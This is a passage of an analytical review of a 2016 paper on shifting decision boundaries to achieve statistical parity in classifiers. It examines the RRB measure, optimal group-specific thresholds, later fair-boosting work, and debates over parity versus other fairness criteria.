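The table omits the suspect result for logistic regression on Singles. One entry has two values because Fish and colleagues print different figures in two places. They also print two figures for FWL on the census data, and that discrepancy matters more because FWL would be close to SDB at 0.517 but slightly worse than unmodified AdaBoost at 0.432.

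On the census data, RRB clearly separates SDB from RR for AdaBoost and logistic regression. Both methods accept enough extra people to reach parity, but with AdaBoost, SDB's gain over the unmodified classifier is nearly four times RR's. Fish and colleagues make the broader claim that RRB distinguishes the methods wherever a naive baseline performs comparably to SDB on the other measures. The German data are the main example of this, but RRB mostly fails to separate SDB from RR there. Their RRB scores differ by at most 0.013 for AdaBoost and logistic regression, well within the run-to-run variation. RM does score lower on the German data, at 0.62 to 0.70.

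Another weakness of RRB is that accepting everyone scores a perfect 1, because the measure counts only people who should be accepted. On the German data, this rule has no bias, a perfect RRB and an error only 0.3 points above that of the support vector machine with SDB, so even the three measures together barely count against it. Fish and colleagues present RRB as a necessary but not sufficient condition for fairness, and they intend it to be read alongside error and bias. But this weakness makes scores hard to compare between datasets. The German scores are presumably high partly because 70% of the people in that dataset have positive labels, so classifiers accept freely.

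A low score is also ambiguous, because the count in the last step includes everyone in the group with a positive original label, not just those whose labels changed. A classifier that misses many high earners will score badly even with no added bias. Fish and colleagues do not report scores for η = 0, which would have shown how much of AdaBoost's 0.437 on the census data is due to the random flips.

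RRB also suits SDB unusually well. Suppose a person has a probability q of a positive original label. In the artificial group, the flips reduce this to 0.8q. A classifier that learns these probabilities correctly and accepts anyone above 0.5 will then accept members of the group only if their q is above 0.625, compared with 0.5 for everyone else. Lowering the group's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 corrects this, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. SDB finds this cut-off by aiming for equal acceptance rates, which is the right target because the groups were formed by a coin toss. In this idealised case, SDB restores exactly the decisions that a classifier trained on the original labels would have made. RM lowers the required q only to about 0.59, less than a third of the way to 0.5, and RR leaves the cut-off unchanged and accepts people at random.

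So the test builds in SDB's two main assumptions, that the two groups deserve equal rates and that the bias has not changed the order of people within the protected group. Fish and colleagues call random bias "comparatively mild" and suggest that others adapt the measure to models of bias from social science. Such a version could be much harder for SDB if its bias affected some members of the protected group more than others.

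## How later research has cited and judged the paper

Three later papers that cite Fish and colleagues mention their work only briefly, and none of them compares SDB with its own method:

- Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, study rules for detaining defendants before trial. They cite the 2016 paper for the definition of statistical parity, but leave it out when they list earlier threshold rules.
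- Iosifidis and Ntoutsi (2019), in *AdaFair*, cite it as a way to "shift the decision boundary of AdaBoost". They test their own boosting method only against others that change the training itself.
- Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, include it in a list of methods that use group-specific thresholds.

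RRB plays no part in these papers' evaluations either. Three papers are a small sample, so somebody else may have tested SDB or RRB.

Reject-option classification, a similar method from 2012, has had more practical use. Two open-source toolkits offer it. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), an experimental comparison of fair classifiers, describes it as a post-processing method for parity. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (2020), a survey, credits Kamiran and colleagues with the idea of changing predictions near the decision boundary.

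The same survey says that in-processing methods, which build fairness into training, have superseded "white-box" post-processing, which alters a model's internals. It does not describe "black-box" methods as superseded, and it counts group-specific boundaries among them. SDB seems to fit this second category because it needs only scores and group membership, although Iosifidis and Ntoutsi classify it as white-box. Theorists have continued to work on group-specific boundaries.

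### The most accurate rule under parity

The later result most relevant to SDB is a theorem by Corbett-Davies and colleagues about parity, which requires the same acceptance rate in both groups. Under the theorem, if a decision maker knows each person's probability q of having a positive label, the most accurate rule that satisfies parity accepts everyone whose q is above a cut-off set separately for each group. If a rule instead accepts one person and rejects another from the same group with a higher q, swapping the two keeps the rates equal and lowers the expected error. RR makes such choices, but SDB avoids them if its scores rank people in the right order.

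The cut-offs follow from a short calculation. Let π_S and π_C be the shares of the population in S and in its complement. Accepting someone adds 1 − 2q errors on average. It also lowers the bias if the person is in S and raises it otherwise, by an amount inversely proportional to the size of the group. If μ is the price of a unit of bias, accepting someone pays off when

in S: 1 − 2q − μ/π_S < 0, so q > 1/2 − μ/(2π_S)

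outside S: 1 − 2q + μ/π_C < 0, so q > 1/2 + μ/(2π_C)

The decision maker raises μ from zero until the bias is gone or within the tolerance. The cut-off shifts more for the smaller group, because each changed decision has more effect on that group's rate. In the census data, the cut-off for women would move about twice as far as the cut-off for men.

SDB moves only the first cut-off, so it has the right form but generally doesn't minimize error. Each of the last few women it accepts adds noticeably to the expected error, while rejecting a man with q just above 1/2 would add almost nothing.

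For example, if two groups are the same size and q is spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 in S and from 0.2 to 1 outside it, a single cut-off of 0.5 accepts 37.5% of S and 62.5% of the others. SDB lowers the cut-off for S to 0.3, which equalises the acceptance rates at 62.5% and adds 2.5 percentage points of error. Cut-offs of 0.4 for S and 0.6 for the others equalise the rates at 50% and add only 1.25 points.

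More generally, if people are spread equally densely around the boundary in both groups, the best rule loses π_C times as much accuracy as SDB. It would avoid about a third of SDB's loss with the census proportions, and about a sixth with the German credit data, where about one person in six is in the protected group. These are rough estimates because real scores are less regular, but they suggest that SDB loses little more accuracy than the best rule when the protected group is small.

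A programmer could find the better rule with the sorted scores that SDB already uses. For each possible acceptance rate, they would accept that share of each group and count the errors, then keep the rate with the fewest errors. SDB tries only the rate at which the classifier already accepts people outside S.

### Refinements from 2022 to 2024

According to Zeng and colleagues, the 2017 theorem showed that the best rules use group-specific thresholds but did not give their exact form. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, derived the cut-offs above for any chosen tolerance. Their 2024 paper replaces that report and adds rules that satisfy several fairness constraints at once, along with methods that adjust the training data or the training itself. Their post-processing method first estimates q with an ordinary learning algorithm, then searches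 for a single number that sets both cut-offs. It is almost as simple to run as SDB and also lets the user choose the remaining bias after training.

Zeng and colleagues also prove that the lowest possible error is a convex function of the permitted bias, so each further equal reduction in bias adds at least as much error as the one before. In the example with evenly spread probabilities, removing half the bias adds only a quarter as much error as removing all of it. This supports the 2016 paper's observation that bias can often fall substantially before accuracy drops much, and is a reason to consider a bias tolerance above zero.

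If many people have exactly the cut-off score, accepting them all may overshoot parity and rejecting them all may fall short. The optimal rule in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) therefore allows a decision maker to accept people at the cut-off with a set probability. Unlike RR, it randomizes only among people with the same score. SDB has no way to split ties, which could matter for boosted stumps because people with the same stump outputs get the same score.

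Work on changing the data before training supports a more favourable view of the random massaging (RM) baseline. *FairRR* (2024) starts from the same optimal thresholds and pursues fairness through randomised response, which alters recorded answers at random with chosen probabilities. Like RM, this can work by shifting the cut-off that a classifier learns. Flipping the negative labels in S with probability 2s/(1 + 2s) lowers the cut-off for S from 1/2 to 1/2 − s. RM instead sets the probability so that the labels have equal rates, which does not guarantee equal rates in the decisions. That may explain much of the bias RM left in the 2016 experiments.

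### Later work on fair boosting

*AdaFair* changes how AdaBoost trains. After each round, the program compares the two groups' error rates under the combined vote of all stumps so far, separately for people with positive and negative labels. For example, if protected people with positive labels are wrongly rejected at a higher rate, the program gives extra weight to those the latest stump misclassified, so that they count more in training the next stump.

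Fair weak learning (FWL), the boosting baseline in the 2016 paper, controls the bias of each stump separately, but unbiased stumps can combine into a biased vote. Suppose three stumps with equal votes each accept a third of both groups. Outside S they all accept the same third, so the majority vote accepts that third. In S each stump accepts a different third, so nobody gets two votes and the majority vote rejects everyone. The combined classifier therefore has a bias of one third, even though each stump has a bias of zero. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi found in their experiments that tracking the fairness of the whole vote worked better than a version that didn't.

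Iosifidis and Ntoutsi also criticise the usual way of measuring accuracy. When few people have positive labels, a classifier can reject nearly all of them and still have a low error rate. They instead use the balanced error, which averages the error rate among people with positive labels and the error rate among those with negative labels. They report improving it by up to 25% over earlier methods. On the census data, choosing the number of stumps by balanced rather than ordinary error raised the share of correctly accepted people by 18% in the protected group and 15% in the other, while correct rejections fell by only 5%.

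Balanced error would have helped Fish and colleagues expose unreasonable methods without any artificial bias. Accepting everyone gets a perfect RRB score, but its balanced error is 50%, the same as for rejecting everyone. This familiar measure would also have clearly separated SDB from RR. By a rough estimate from the AdaBoost averages on the census data, SDB's new acceptances raise the share of high earners it accepts by about 6.7 points and lower the share of other people it rejects by about 5.9 points. Its balanced error therefore falls by about 0.4 points, even though its ordinary error rises by 2.9. Under RR, balanced error rises by more than three points.

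### Is parity the right target?

All these comparisons use parity as the goal, but many researchers reject it. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi object that parity does not ensure that the right people get the favourable decisions, a point Kun had conceded in 2015. They instead use equalized odds, which requires equal error rates in both groups. Parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups' true rates differ.

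Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed a weaker alternative in 2016, equality of opportunity. It requires a classifier to accept the same share of people with positive labels in each group, so a perfect classifier always satisfies it. It relies on the labels, which is a weakness when they reflect discrimination. Suppose a bank's officers approved 60 of 100 creditworthy men but only 30 of 100 creditworthy women, and those approvals serve as the labels. A classifier that copied the officers exactly would accept everyone with a positive label, so it would satisfy equality of opportunity while repeating the discrimination. It would violate parity if equal numbers of men and women applied and the officers approved nobody else.

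Parity is easier to defend when the labels record the decisions of people who may have discriminated than when they record outcomes such as repayment. The census labels are an awkward case for Fish and colleagues because they record income, which is a fact even if discrimination helped produce it. A lender who wants to know what an applicant can repay has reason to predict actual income. The paper's argument depends on regarding the whole income gap as unjust, and does not require errors in the records.

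Requiring parity can also harm people who are not subject to the decision. Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to compare rules that each detained 30% of them. The rule that aimed only at public safety detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Under parity, 17% of the detainees were people the safety-only rule would have released, and the estimated violent crime by released defendants was 9% higher. These estimates count arrests for violent crime within two years, so any racial bias in arrests would affect them.

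One compromise is to require parity only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues equalised detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions, they estimated that violent crime would increase by 4%. Applying this to the census data would mean comparing men and women who work similar hours, which would address the part of the pay gap that Fish and colleagues set aside. Somebody still has to decide which differences are legitimate, and prior convictions can reflect unequal policing.

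### Using group membership in the decision

SDB also requires the decision maker to know each applicant's group and to treat applicants with the same score differently. Fish and colleagues accept this, agreeing with Dwork and colleagues that knowing the protected attribute helps to promote fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues put more weight on the conflict between such rules and the ordinary idea that equality means holding everyone to the same standard. They show that the conflict is inherent in parity, since the two groups' optimal cut-offs will almost never be the same in practice.

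Hiding group membership from the classifier does not remove the conflict. Zeng and colleagues extend their theory to this case. For parity, the same calculation as before gives a cut-off that depends on a person's other attributes x:

1/2 + (μ/2) · (Pr[not in S | x]/π_C − Pr[in S | x]/π_S)

The cut-off is lower for people whose attributes more closely resemble those of the protected group. With the census proportions and μ = 0.1, it is about 0.39 for someone whose job, hours and other answers make them 80% likely to be a woman, and about 0.55 for someone who is 10% likely to be one. A man in a typically female job can therefore face a lower cut-off than a woman in a typically male job, even though the rule is meant to protect women. If the decision maker could use sex directly, the cut-offs at the same μ would be about 0.35 for every woman and 0.57 for every man.

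Using group membership directly also allows at least as much accuracy for the same bias, because a decision maker who knows the groups can always ignore them. This does not prove that SDB beats every method that hides membership, since SDB is not the best rule that uses it. Still, if parity is the goal, it makes hiding membership hard to justify on grounds of accuracy or equal treatment.

*Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification* (Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues, 2024) models the trade-off between fairness and accuracy under four practical scenarios for what data a classifier can use. Such restrictions can rule out SDB, which cannot run if nobody records group membership. A lender that collects this information only for auditing could measure the bias but could not apply the shift.

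### Accuracy measured against unbiased labels

The theorem about optimal cut-offs counts errors against the given labels. If those labels are biased, a rule with more measured errors may make better decisions. RRB avoids this problem by using artificial bias, but it doesn't measure overall accuracy.

A small calculation with the same kind of bias shows how much the choice of labels matters. Take two groups of equal size, with the original probability q spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both. In the protected group, flip 20% of the positive labels to negative. Then compare three rules that know the resulting probabilities exactly:

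| Rule | Bias | Error on the altered labels | Error on the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off of 0.5 | 0.125 | 26.9% | 25.8% |
| SDB | 0 | 27.5% | 25.0% |
| Least error under parity, on the altered labels | 0 | 27.2% | 25.3% |

SDB looks like the worst of the three rules on the altered labels, but the ranking reverses on the original labels, where SDB is the best. Only the protected group's labels were wrong, so only that group's cut-off needed to change. The rule the theorem supports also raises the cut-off for everyone else, so it rejects some people it should have accepted.

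Researchers who simulated biased data and kept the unbiased labels for evaluation have also found that accuracy can rise as fairness improves. The trade-off in the 2016 paper's main results may therefore come partly from its labels. If discrimination produced the whole gap between groups as RRB assumes, the 2.9 points of error that SDB adds to AdaBoost on the census data would overstate the true loss of accuracy, and accuracy might even have improved. The loss is real if the gap reflects real differences in what the lender or employer needs to predict. Neither the census labels nor a test with artificial bias can show which is true.
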